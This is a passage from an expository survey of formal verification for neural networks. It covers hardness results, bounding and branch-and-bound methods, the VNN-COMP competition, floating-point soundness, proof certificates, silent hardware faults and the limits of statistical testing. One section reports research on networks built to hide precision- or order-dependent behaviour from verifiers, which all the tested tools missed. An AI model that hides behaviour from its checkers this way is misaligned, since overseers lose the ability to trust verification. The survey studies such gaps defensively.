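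Simplifying the network hardly makes verification easier. Sälzer and Lange proved that reachability remains NP-hard even if all weights and biases are zero, one negative number or one positive number. Bournez and colleagues proved the same for feedforward networks with at most four neurons in each layer, provided there can be many layers. Limiting the total number of ReLU neurons does help, because the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed limit, although 20 neurons can already require solving about a million linear programs.

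Verification is also computationally hard for networks with smooth activation functions. For sigmoid and tanh, allowing a small tolerance makes the problem decidable. Bournez and colleagues considered a version in which the verifier only has to distinguish networks whose outputs come within a distance δ of the forbidden outputs from networks whose outputs stay more than 2δ away. This version is NP-complete for networks with at most six neurons per layer.

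### Loops and transformers

Verification can take even more computation for networks that run in a loop or read long texts. *NEXP* is defined like NP, except that the proofs may be exponentially long and checking them may take exponential time. *EXPSPACE* contains the problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory, including all of NEXP. The hardest problems in these two classes provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

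Complexity theorists measure cost relative to the length of the question, so it matters how one writes down a limit on the number of rounds. A limit of one million takes seven digits, but a million strokes if one writes a stroke for each round. The results of Bournez and colleagues for loops, and of Sälzer and colleagues for transformer encoders with limited text length or fixed-width numbers, depend on this:

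| System | Question | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network in a loop | Can it reach the target region within T rounds, with T in strokes? | NP-complete |
| ReLU network in a loop | The same, with T in digits | NEXP-complete |
| Idealised transformer encoder | Does it accept a text of at most n symbols, with n in strokes? | NP-complete |
| Idealised transformer encoder | The same, with n in digits | NEXP-complete |
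| Fixed-width encoder with periodic position markers | Does it accept any text at all? | In NEXP |
| Fixed-width encoder with arbitrary position markers | Does it accept any text at all? | NEXP-hard |

Bournez and colleagues conclude that the computation needed for verification grows with the number of steps, not with the width of the network. For example, if a car's controller has 100 ReLU neurons and makes ten decisions per second, an hour of driving takes 36,000 steps. The network unrolled over those steps has 3.6 million neurons, even before adding a description of how the car moves.

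In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied transformers with *unique hard attention*, where each position takes information only from the position with the highest score. A fixed rule breaks ties by choosing the leftmost or rightmost candidate, and some layers can restrict attention to earlier or later positions. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, even if all its numbers have a fixed width. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for the problem therefore takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, growing like 2 to the power of 2ᴺ, where N is the transformer's size.

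The reason is that a small transformer can check a very long text. For instance, it can check that a text consists of cells numbered 0000 to 1111 and that neighbouring cells contain only permitted combinations of symbols. Four binary digits can number 16 cells, and N digits can number 2ᴺ. Bergsträßer and colleagues use such cells as the tape of a Turing machine and build a transformer that accepts only a correct record of the machine's run. A machine with a tape of 1,024 binary cells can count through 2¹⁰²⁴ values, a number with 309 digits, before it halts. The shortest text that the transformer accepts has to record every step.

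Every language model in use has a maximum input length, but the number of possible inputs is still enormous. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that reads prompts of up to a million words has 100,000 to the power of 1,000,000 possible full-length prompts, a number with 5,000,001 digits. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of only 20 words. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a sound verifier that can only query the model needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs. A verifier that reads the weights avoids this only if it can treat large groups of inputs together.

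### How verifiers group the cases

Verifiers for ReLU networks group on/off patterns and try to rule out many of them with a single calculation. If both inputs to the example network are between 0 and 9, and the component after it can only store numbers up to 10, then the network's output must never exceed 10. The network meets this requirement, since its largest output is about 9.77, at (9, 0).

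*Interval bounds* take the least computation of any method. The verifier starts from the range of each input and computes a range for each neuron in turn, as if all of them varied independently. The hidden neurons can reach at most 4.77, 10.17 and 9.27, and none can fall below 0, so the output must lie between 0.07 and 18.75. This range is correct but too wide to be useful here. Its upper limit is so high because the second neuron is largest at (0, 9) and the third at (9, 0), and no single input maximizes both. A verifier that stops here is sound but incomplete, and it returns "unknown" because it has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

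*Linear relaxation* retains more of the connection between neurons and inputs. If the sum z that enters a ReLU neuron can vary from a negative number l to a positive number u, the graph of the neuron's value h has a bend at zero. The verifier replaces the bent graph with the triangle around it:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle contains every true value of the neuron, so any limit that holds for the triangle also holds for the network, and one linear program covers all patterns. For the third neuron, l is −9.27 and u is 9.27, which gives h₃ ≤ (z₃ + 9.27)/2. Using triangles for the second and third neurons lowers the output's upper limit from 18.75 to 13.56, but the answer is still "unknown".

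*Branch and bound* then picks a neuron that could be either on or off and treats the two cases separately, each with its own relaxation. If the third neuron is off, the limit for the output is 9.06, and if it is on, 9.77. Both are below 10, which completes the proof with two subproblems instead of eight. If either limit had been above 10, the verifier would have split that case again on the second neuron. The method is complete because, after enough splits, every neuron is fixed and no triangles remain. In the worst case, it has to go through all 2ⁿ patterns.

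The amount of splitting needed depends on the requirement as well as the network. The relaxation needs no splitting for the requirement "at least as large as both inputs". All the hidden neurons have positive weights in the output, so the lowest output lies on the lower edges of the triangles. These edges are the ReLU graph itself, so the relaxation gives the exact minimum, 0.0016. Proving the same requirement with interval bounds would mean cutting the inputs into small squares, less than 0.0015 wide near (9, 9).

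If the relaxation finds a point that appears to violate the requirement, the verifier can run the network on it. On the larger domain up to 10, the relaxation finds (10, 10), and the network's output there, 9.994, confirms that the point is a real counterexample. But a point may violate the requirement only in the relaxed version of the network, and then the verifier has to keep splitting.

Sälzer and Lange also describe a translation for general-purpose optimisation software. It gives each neuron an extra variable, either 0 or 1, to represent whether the neuron is on or off. It needs upper and lower limits for every neuron's sum, so it is guaranteed to work only if every input has a limited range.

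Much recent work tries to get better bounds from each split. *Clip and Verify*, a 2025 presentation by the α,β-CROWN Team, which develops a leading verifier, describes a method that uses each new constraint to shrink the input ranges. In the example, when the second neuron is off, −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂ ≤ 0. Since x₁ is at most 9, x₂ can be at most 0.80, so the verifier can discard more than nine tenths of the square before it computes anything else. In the team's own tests, the largest reduction in the number of subproblems was 96%, on one benchmark. The team also reports that its method finished control tasks, including one with a simulated quadrotor drone, on which the methods it was compared with ran out of time.

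### Verifiers in competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares such tools every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers run all tools on the same kind of rented hardware, with standard file formats for networks and requirements, and that the developers choose their tools' settings. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe an instance in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* as a network, a property and a time limit. They report that eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones.

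A typical property is *robustness*. Given an image, for example of a handwritten digit, the verifier has to prove that the network's classification stays the same if each pixel changes by at most a small amount. Bournez and colleagues note that this is a reachability problem. The permitted images form a box around the original, and the verifier must determine whether the network assigns any of them to a different class.

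The competition shows which tools are faster on a common set of problems. It cannot show what fraction of all networks people can verify, because an organiser who wants to compare tools has to choose problems that at least some of them can solve. A tool that reaches the time limit has also learned nothing about whether the property is true. In the 2022 competition, the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, yet each solved many instances that the other did not. An engineer with a difficult proof therefore has good reason to try several verifiers. (In 2025 some counterexamples were valid on one machine but not on another, so the VNN-COMP organisers computed the results both with and without a small tolerance.)

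### Why practice is often easier than the worst case

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size. The networks in the hardness proof encode logic puzzles, and networks trained on images are unlikely to resemble them. But Sälzer and Lange observe that ordinary networks easily meet the structural conditions for NP-hardness, so if a particular network is easy to verify, that must be because of its weights or the property being verified.

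Robustness is often easier to verify because the property covers only a small region of inputs, where many neurons cannot switch on or off. In the example network, if x₁ lies between 4 and 5 and x₂ between 7 and 8, the first two neurons are always on and the third is always off. A single linear expression then gives the output across the whole region, and the output exceeds the larger input by at least 0.0236. Similarly, if a network has thousands of neurons but only 20 can switch near a given image, the verifier has at most about a million on-off patterns to check, and far fewer with good bounds.

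The proof, however, covers only that small region. A thousand test images give a thousand proofs, each about images almost identical to one of the thousand. In the pedestrian detector example, the training images contained nobody behind a large umbrella. If the test images have the same gap, an image of such a person is not close to any of them, and none of the proofs applies. To verify the detector for these people, somebody would first have to mathematically describe a larger region that includes them, and many more neurons could switch within that region.

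### Training for verifiability

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Training normally minimises a measure of the network's errors on the examples. Engineers can add a term that penalises loose bounds or neurons that are close to switching, so the verifier has fewer cases to split. Either term can reduce accuracy, because training no longer optimises only for fit to the examples.

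Another approach limits how fast the output can change. A network is *K-Lipschitz* if a change in the input never causes a change in the output more than K times as large. Given K and the correct class's lead in score, simple arithmetic shows how far the input can move before another class could overtake it, without a search through patterns.

A good value of K is hard to find. A common method computes a limit for each layer and multiplies the limits, which assumes that the worst cases of all layers coincide. The resulting overestimate is mild in the example network. If each input changes by at most 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.203, which happens where the second neuron is off. Adding up the sizes of the weights layer by layer gives a limit of 0.316. In a network with many layers, such overestimates multiply.

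Drawing on earlier studies, Agarwal and colleagues argue that Lipschitz limits on a whole network suit transformers badly. A transformer often has to direct its attention sharply to one position, so a small change in the scores must be able to have a large effect, which a strict limit prevents. They also argue that training under such limits lowers accuracy and gives guarantees that cover only very small changes. Another problem is that the limits apply to distances between the lists of numbers that represent words, while a user changes whole words. These objections carry less weight for a small controller with a few numerical inputs, where a designer may prefer a slightly less accurate network that a verifier can handle.

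### What researchers have proved for language models

Verification work on language models has so far concentrated on simpler stand-ins. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents the first automatic verifier for C-RASP, a small programming language that describes what transformers can compute by counting. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether brackets are balanced. It counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position, and accepts if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end.

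The verifier translates such a program into Lustre, a language for control software in embedded systems, for which good verification tools exist. These tools can try to prove, for texts of any length, that two programs accept the same texts or that one accepts only texts that the other also accepts. The general problem is undecidable for C-RASP, so the tools cannot succeed on every program. On the benchmarks of Jiang and colleagues, learning a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total.

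The proof applies to the C-RASP program. Existing methods can translate only certain idealised transformers into such programs, and Jiang and colleagues state that these methods do not work on networks trained in the usual way. They learn their programs directly from examples of accepted and rejected texts. The proof does not cover a transformer trained on the same examples, which may behave differently on other texts.

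Agarwal and colleagues start from a transformer with a single attention layer. They show that a recurrent network can compute softmax attention exactly by keeping two running totals. They then approximate the recurrent network by a *weighted automaton*, a machine with finitely many states whose transitions carry numbers such as probabilities. Established algorithms can compare and check such automata.

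The approximation requires a table with one row and one column for every text up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and a maximum length of two, the table has about ten billion rows. The method is therefore far from practical for a full-sized language model, even without accounting for its many layers.

They also propose a statistical test that needs only samples of a model's output. It accepts if, with high confidence, the distribution of outputs is close to that of some weighted automaton. A model that passes can still make rare errors. They measure distance by adding up the absolute differences in probability over all texts. At a distance of 0.001, the model could still produce texts that the automaton never produces with a total probability of 0.0005, or about 500 times in a million outputs.

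## Differences between the verified model and the running system

The proofs described so far are about networks that calculate with real numbers. The computer in a car calculates with *floating-point numbers*, which have a limited number of digits, and it may add them in a different order from the formula. A correct proof about the real-number network may therefore not hold for the program that runs.

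### Rounding and the order of additions

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a significand, which holds the digits. The common 32-bit format can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. Just above that, neighbouring numbers are 2 apart, so the computer rounds 16,777,217 back down to 16,777,216. As a result,

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

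The 64-bit format has the same problem from 2⁵³ onwards.

Each neuron computes a sum of this kind, often with hundreds of terms. A single processor core might add the terms one after another. A graphics processor (GPU), which performs thousands of calculations at once, adds groups of terms separately and then combines the partial sums. The grouping can depend on the software library, the hardware and the number of inputs processed together. In some operations, the GPU adds each partial sum to the total as soon as it is ready. The order can then change between runs, so the same program can give different outputs for the same input on the same machine. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another cause in large clusters: after a network card fails, the communication software may combine the machines' results in a different order.

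Rounding can also break a property of a single activation function. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 32-bit version can decrease. It gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for an x 0.000003 larger.

Such small differences can break the guarantee only if they exceed the margin in the proof. For inputs between 0 and 9, the output of the network that approximates the larger of two numbers exceeds the larger input by at least 0.0016. In 32-bit arithmetic, the network's rounding errors total less than 0.0001, whatever the order of operations, so the guarantee still holds. BF16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, has only about two or three significant decimal digits. Between 8 and 16, its numbers are 0.0625 apart, so a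 single rounding can shift the result by 0.031, about twenty times the margin. The proof then no longer shows that the program meets the requirement, although the program may still meet it.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the output of the real-number network, and *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output that the deployed program can produce. Developers of verifiers have long accounted for rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations, but this achieves only theoretical soundness, because even a verifier that calculated exactly would be analysing the real-number network.

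Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of additions as the deployed program. If the order is unknown or varies, the bounds miss a possible result for some sums. The same holds for the more advanced bounding methods they examined.

They also tested eight well-known verifiers in ten configurations, including several versions of β-CROWN, on 100 images of handwritten digits. They modified a digit-recognition network for these tests so that its behaviour depended on the numerical precision or the order of additions. One modified network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Every configuration detected the easiest of the three order-dependent versions, but all of them missed the hidden behaviour in the hardest one and in the precision test,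 so none was practically sound.

These networks were built to deceive a verifier, and the hardest version did not misbehave in any of the eight environments where Szász and colleagues ran it. The results are therefore most relevant to someone who receives a network from a supplier they do not trust. Manino and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about ordinary networks. They translated verification problems from the VNN-COMP competition into C code and found that the known counterexamples still violated the requirement in 32-bit arithmetic for 206 of 208 problems. Rounding rarely changed the answer in those networks, but the check covered only known violations, so it is unknown how many proofs of safety would still hold after the translation.

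Practical soundness takes more computation because the verifier has to account for every order in which the system might add numbers. Three numbers can be added in three ways, depending on which two are added first, but ten numbers can be added in about 34 million ways. To get the tightest correct bound, the verifier needs the order that gives the smallest or largest result. Szász and colleagues show that simple rules, such as starting with the largest number, do not always find this order. They suspect that finding it is NP-hard but have not proved it, although the similar problem of finding the order with the smallest worst-case error is known to be NP-hard.

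A verifier can avoid this search by using a looser bound that holds for every order, as in the 32-bit calculation above. Such a bound works well when the terms are of moderate size, but when very large terms cancel, as in the sum with 16,777,216, it becomes so wide that the verifier must return "unknown".

Engineers can also make the system add numbers in a fixed order, which the verifier must then follow too. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural network computations within a tolerance, describes software that makes results reproducible as slow and laborious to engineer. At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues found that a fixed order changed the time per training step by less than 0.01%, although engineers had to rewrite some operations by hand. The loss of speed may therefore be small for a company that controls its own software.

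### Verifying the code

Another approach is to verify the program itself, including its floating-point operations. Tools for this have existed for years. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 verification tasks in C. The tasks range from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time per task.

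Most verdicts were inconclusive. On average, the tools answered 11% of tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly, so more than a fifth of all definite answers were wrong. Nearly all of the wrong answers were false alarms, which waste engineers' time by reporting violations that do not exist. Only one tool, PeSCo, gave false "safe" verdicts, which are more serious because they could put a faulty network on the road. It gave ten.

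Developers built these tools to find errors such as invalid memory accesses in general C programs, including device drivers, rather than to verify neural networks. Many of the tools do not fully support the mathematical functions that activation functions use, and they lack neural network verifiers' specialised methods for ruling out many on/off patterns at once. The average tool solved 42% of the tasks about individual layers but only 3% of those about networks trained for control. These results show how far existing software verifiers can go with neural network code, but they provide little evidence about what a purpose-built tool could do.

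The results for the tool ESBMC show that progress has been uneven. Its 2024 version solved 162 tasks without a mistake. The 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114, again without a mistake. (Manino and colleagues are themselves involved in developing ESBMC.)

### Proof certificates and fixed-point arithmetic

A verifier is a large program and can contain bugs too. In *NeuroCodeBench*, Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues (2023) tested six software verifiers on an earlier collection of 607 properties and found many incorrect verdicts. This led ESBMC's developers to discover that they had implemented one of its proof methods wrongly. After they corrected the tool, its incorrect verdicts on the later collection fell from 295 to zero.

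Verifying a mature neural network verifier directly would be nearly infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Instead, the verifier can output a *proof certificate*, a record of its reasoning that a much smaller program can check. When the verifier finds a violation, the counterexample is enough, because anyone can run the network on it to confirm the violation, but a claim that no counterexample exists needs a different kind of evidence.

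The example network shows what this evidence can look like. Suppose that both inputs are at most 9, that x₂ is at least as large as x₁, and that the output is smaller than x₂. The earlier formula for this region then requires

0.0048x₁ + 0.0028x₂ > 0.07.

Multiplying x₁ ≤ 9 by 0.0048 and x₂ ≤ 9 by 0.0028, and adding the results, gives

0.0048x₁ + 0.0028x₂ ≤ 0.0684.

These cannot both be true, so this region contains no counterexample. The certificate consists of the multipliers 0.0048 and 0.0028. The checker only has to multiply and add a few fractions, which it can do exactly, no matter how the verifier found the multipliers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) develops this idea into a system in which nobody needs to trust the verifier. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check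 a certificate grows only linearly with the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

The full proof needs a contradiction for every case the verifier splits off, so it can become very long. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing facts that the verifier derived but did not need. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. Scale is still a problem. A common way to handle a large network is to verify a simplified one that covers all behaviours of the original, but *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) states that existing proof-producing tools do not support this. It proposes adding a second proof that the simplification is valid.

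The checker also has to be correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the checker built into Marabou, a widely used verifier, calculates with floating-point numbers. Researchers have since produced a checker with a machine-checked proof of its correctness. Certificates protect against bugs in the verifier, but a certificate about the real-number network does not apply to the floating-point program.

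*Fixed-point arithmetic* addresses that difference by storing every number as a whole multiple of a fixed unit, such as 0.0001. Additions are then exact as long as the numbers stay within the permitted range, so their order no longer matters. Multiplications are still rounded, each with an error of at most half a unit. With a unit of 0.0001, the errors in the example network add up to at most 0.000355. This is below the margin of 0.0016, so the real-number proof also covers the fixed-point program. With a unit of 0.001, the possible error would exceed the margin. Szász and colleagues consider it a possible route to practical soundness. Fixed-point arithmetic suits a small controller whose values have known limits better than a large network whose values differ greatly in size.

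### Hardware faults

Even a proof about the exact code assumes that the processor carries out every instruction correctly. But radiation can flip a bit in memory, and a worn or badly made circuit can miscalculate. Engineers call it *silent data corruption* when hardware produces a wrong value without reporting an error.

The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. The example network multiplies the value of its third neuron by 0.97, which the 32-bit format stores as 1.94 × 2⁻¹. The format adds 127 to the exponent, so the eight exponent bits contain 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the first of these bits flips, they contain 254, and the weight becomes about 3.3 × 10³⁸. If the seventh flips, the weight drops to 0.2425. The output for the inputs (3, 2) is then 2.30 instead of 3.05, which is wrong but looks plausible. The output for (4, 9) is still correct because the third neuron is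 off. A flip in the last bit of the significand changes the weight by only about 0.00000006.

Real hardware faults often flip more than one bit in a result. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a simulation of faults in a GPU's circuits that took more than three million simulator hours. Single-bit flips made up only a minority of the bit-flip patterns that reached the results. An engineer who tests a network's tolerance by flipping one bit at a time will therefore miss most of these patterns.

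The best recent measurements come from the training of large language models, which uses thousands of GPUs for weeks. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance and found 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one incident about every eight days. Zheng and colleagues cite Meta figures that also work out to about one incident every eight days, on 16,000 GPUs, and a Google report of one every one to two weeks. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a Meta analysis that found silent data corruption on about 1 in 1,000 machines. All of these figures include only detected corruption.

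Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure in training. Others can do damage without being noticed. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) cites experiments in which exponent bits flipped during training made the resulting language model's predictions measurably worse, and others in which permanent GPU faults distorted the weights without any unusual sign in the training curve. A proof made after training covers such distorted weights, because the verifier reads the weights as they are, but it does not cover weights that later change in memory or GPU calculation errors while the network is in use.

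Standard stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, according to a study of 23 such devices by Zheng and colleagues. Only a quarter of the faults showed up before the GPUs went into service, and about 40% appeared roughly a year later. The errors often occurred only in certain operations and for certain input values. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to detect and repair flipped bits, did not detect them because the faults were in the circuits that calculate. Separately, Lei and colleagues found a flipped bit in GPU memory that error correction should have caught but did not.

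One could try to prove instead that a network tolerates such faults. In a simple model, each neuron may *crash*, meaning it outputs zero. In the example network with inputs (4, 9), a crash of the third neuron changes nothing, but a crash of the second lowers the output from 9.03 to 0.82. With three neurons, one can check all eight combinations of crashes, but each added neuron doubles the number. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues proved in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (2019) that calculating the expected change in the output is NP-hard when neurons with smooth activation functions crash independently at random. This remains true for a fixed number of layers, and even if the answer only has to be correct to within a constant error.

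One analysis of neuron crashes assumes that crashes are rare and independent, that layers are wide and that neighbouring neurons do similar things. It uses a quick calculation to estimate how much the output will change, and from this derives limits on the probability of a large error. The independence assumption fits the experimental hardware the analysis was meant for, in which each neuron is a separate physical component. It fits a defective GPU less well, because one faulty circuit can corrupt the values of many neurons and do so again whenever similar inputs recur.

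## Missing specifications and the limits of testing

Even if a proof covers the exact code and the hardware works, it shows only that the system meets the written requirement. Nobody can write a complete requirement for a pedestrian detector. A formula that correctly classified pixels as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" would make the detector unnecessary. Albarghouthi contrasts such tasks with computing a factorial, where one can check the program against the mathematical definition. Recognising a cat in an image and translating English into Hindi have no such definition, which is why engineers train networks to do them.

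The labelled training images partly replace the missing definition. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues quote the slogan "data is the new specification" in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023). But the labels give the correct answer only for those images. If none of them shows a person behind a large umbrella, a detector that misses such people can still agree with all the data. In *Safe AI* (2022), Rueß and Burton call a difference between the intended and the specified function a *semantic gap*. One cause they give is an environment too complex and unpredictable to describe in full. Another is that machines are taking over decisions that people used to make by intuition or ethical judgement.

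### What a robustness proof leaves out

Since verifiers cannot prove that a detector recognises pedestrians, they usually prove that it is robust to small changes in an image. Robustness does not require the classification to be correct. A detector that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust. If a detector misses a person behind an umbrella, a robustness proof for that image would only show that it still misses the person when the pixels change slightly.

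The network that approximates the larger of two numbers has the same problem. Changing each input by at most 0.1 never changes its output by more than 0.203, so one could reasonably call it robust. But when the first input is within 0.1 of −10 and the second is within 0.1 of −20, the output stays between about 9.86 and 10.26, although the correct answer is about −10. The stability proof is correct even though these outputs are all wrong by about 20.

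Verifiers can avoid part of this problem by starting from images that the network classifies correctly. The label gives the correct answer for one image, and the proof extends it to slightly altered versions of that image. The proof assumes that no small change alters the correct answer, which is doubtful for a distant pedestrian who occupies only a few pixels.

Adding requirements does not turn validation into verification, because somebody eventually has to compare a description with the world. A verifier compares one formal description with another, for example a network's weights with a contract. If engineers doubt the contract, they can write a broader one and prove that the original implies it, but then they have to ask whether the broader contract describes what people on the road need. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*,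 point out that proofs in general apply to a formal description of the product and its environment, and that formal methods do not help if that description is wrong. A bridge builder can allow for an inaccurate model by making the bridge stronger than the calculations require. Software has no comparable safety margin, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable load.

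### Requirements that people can state

Engineers can still state and prove partial requirements. Albarghouthi's examples include a speed limit for a factory robot and a rule that a collision-avoidance network should turn an aircraft right if an intruder approaches from the left. He also mentions consistency requirements. For example, if a network reports that object A is on top of B and B is on top of C, it should not also report that C is on top of A. Engineers can check this without knowing what the objects are.

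Rueß and Burton formulate a requirement of this sort for automatic emergency braking. Let S be the set of states that the designers consider safe, described for example by the car's speed and its distance from other objects. The requirement is that the braking system EB, when it starts in S, always keeps the car in S:

EB(S) ⊆ S.

This needs no definition of a pedestrian, but it depends on correct distances, which the car gets from its sensors and neural networks. Bensalem and colleagues point out the same dependence in a formal specification for an unmanned aircraft. The specification includes the condition that the horizontal distance to an intruder is greater than 250, but does not consider that the perception software may get this distance wrong.

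Engineers could therefore prove that the car brakes whenever the detector reports a pedestrian within a certain distance. Such a proof is useful because it rules out a class of errors in the planning and braking software. Engineers still have to test how often the detector fails to report a pedestrian.

### How many tests a small probability takes

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

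p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n failure-free trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is approximately 3/n. If the true probability were higher, a tester would see n successes in a row less than 5% of the time. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 trials, the exact bound is 0.0295 and the approximation gives 0.03.

If a tester draws both inputs to the example network at random between 0 and 10, the output is smaller than the larger input in about 1.7% of cases, all near the corner (10, 10). A hundred such tests have a 17% chance of missing the problem, and it takes 171 tests to bring that chance below 5%.

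Safety-critical systems need much smaller failure probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini give several requirements from their time, and the bound translates them into test lengths. (A *demand* is an occasion on which a protection system has to act, for instance by shutting down a reactor.)

| Largest permitted failure probability | Failure-free operation needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per demand, the best that UK nuclear guidelines let anyone assume for safety-critical software | 30,000 demands |
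| 10⁻⁹ per hour, for catastrophic failures in civil airliners | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |
| 10⁻¹² per hour, for a processor in urban trains | 3 trillion hours, or about 340 million years |

Requiring no more than one failure in a billion hours is less excessive than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini note that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

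The 340,000 years apply to a single copy of the system. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would accumulate three billion hours in a little over eight years. But the public would be using the system all that time, before the test could establish its safety. The manufacturer would also have to leave the software unchanged throughout, since evidence about one version does not automatically apply to the next.

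In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculate how long one would expect to wait for a single failure if the probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. The answer is ten billion hours of operation, which would take 1.14 million years with one copy or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even this is optimistic, because one observed failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

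### Repairing the system and testing faster

In practice, engineers repair software when a test fails, so its reliability should improve. *Reliability growth models* extrapolate from this improvement. Butler and Finelli apply such a model to data on six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 between the first and the sixth repair. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would reach the required level at ten inputs per second. But testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd bug to appear. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.) For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

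Littlewood and Strigini explain the pattern by differences in how often faults cause failures. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later repair takes longer and improves the system less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution. Most growth models also assume that repairs introduce no new faults. This assumption is risky for ordinary software and riskier for a neural network, because retraining the network on the missed pedestrians can change its output on any other image.

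Testing can also run faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input per day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to 1.3 years, or to 32 years at one input per hour. A network that processes camera images many times per second saves far less time this way. Somebody also has to decide whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than computing it.

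In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that the basic message of their earlier work was still valid, although faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then shifts to whether the simulation is faithful and whether the *test oracle*, the program or person that judges the outputs, is trustworthy. The oracle for a program that returns the larger of two numbers is a single comparison, but for a pedestrian detector it is usually a person who labels images. If one label in a thousand is wrong, the labels alone cannot confirm that the detector fails only once in a million images.

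Testers could also try to choose tests that are more likely to find defects. In ordinary software, they measure how many lines of code their tests execute, and some researchers similarly measure how many neurons their tests activate. Bensalem and colleagues report that this measure correlates only weakly with defects, so activating more neurons doesn't necessarily reveal more defects. This seems plausible, since a neuron has no separate task that a tester could check.

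### What earlier evidence adds

The 3/n bound uses nothing but the test results, whereas engineers usually know more about a system than that. Bayesian statistics lets them express this knowledge as a probability distribution over the failure rate and then update it with the test results. After t₀ hours without failure, Littlewood and Strigini get the following probability that the next t hours will also be free of failures:

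((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

The numbers a and b describe the engineer's belief before the test. Roughly, a acts like a number of failures already seen, and b like a number of hours already observed. For an engineer who starts out knowing nothing, a = 1 and b = 0, and the formula becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure then has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. Engineers would have to observe a billion failure-free hours before the system had an even chance of running for another billion.

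Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but only if it is already almost strong enough without the test. Suppose that a is 1, that the engineer wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, and that there is time to test for 1,000. Then b has to be 999,000, which means the engineer must already believe that the system has an even chance of running for 999,000 hours without failure. The successful test raises this to a million.

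Such a strong belief would need evidence of its own, which could come from the developers' record. If a development method has succeeded in all n earlier projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, leaving about an 8% chance that the next product will miss its target. The calculation assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. They conclude that combining a good record with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

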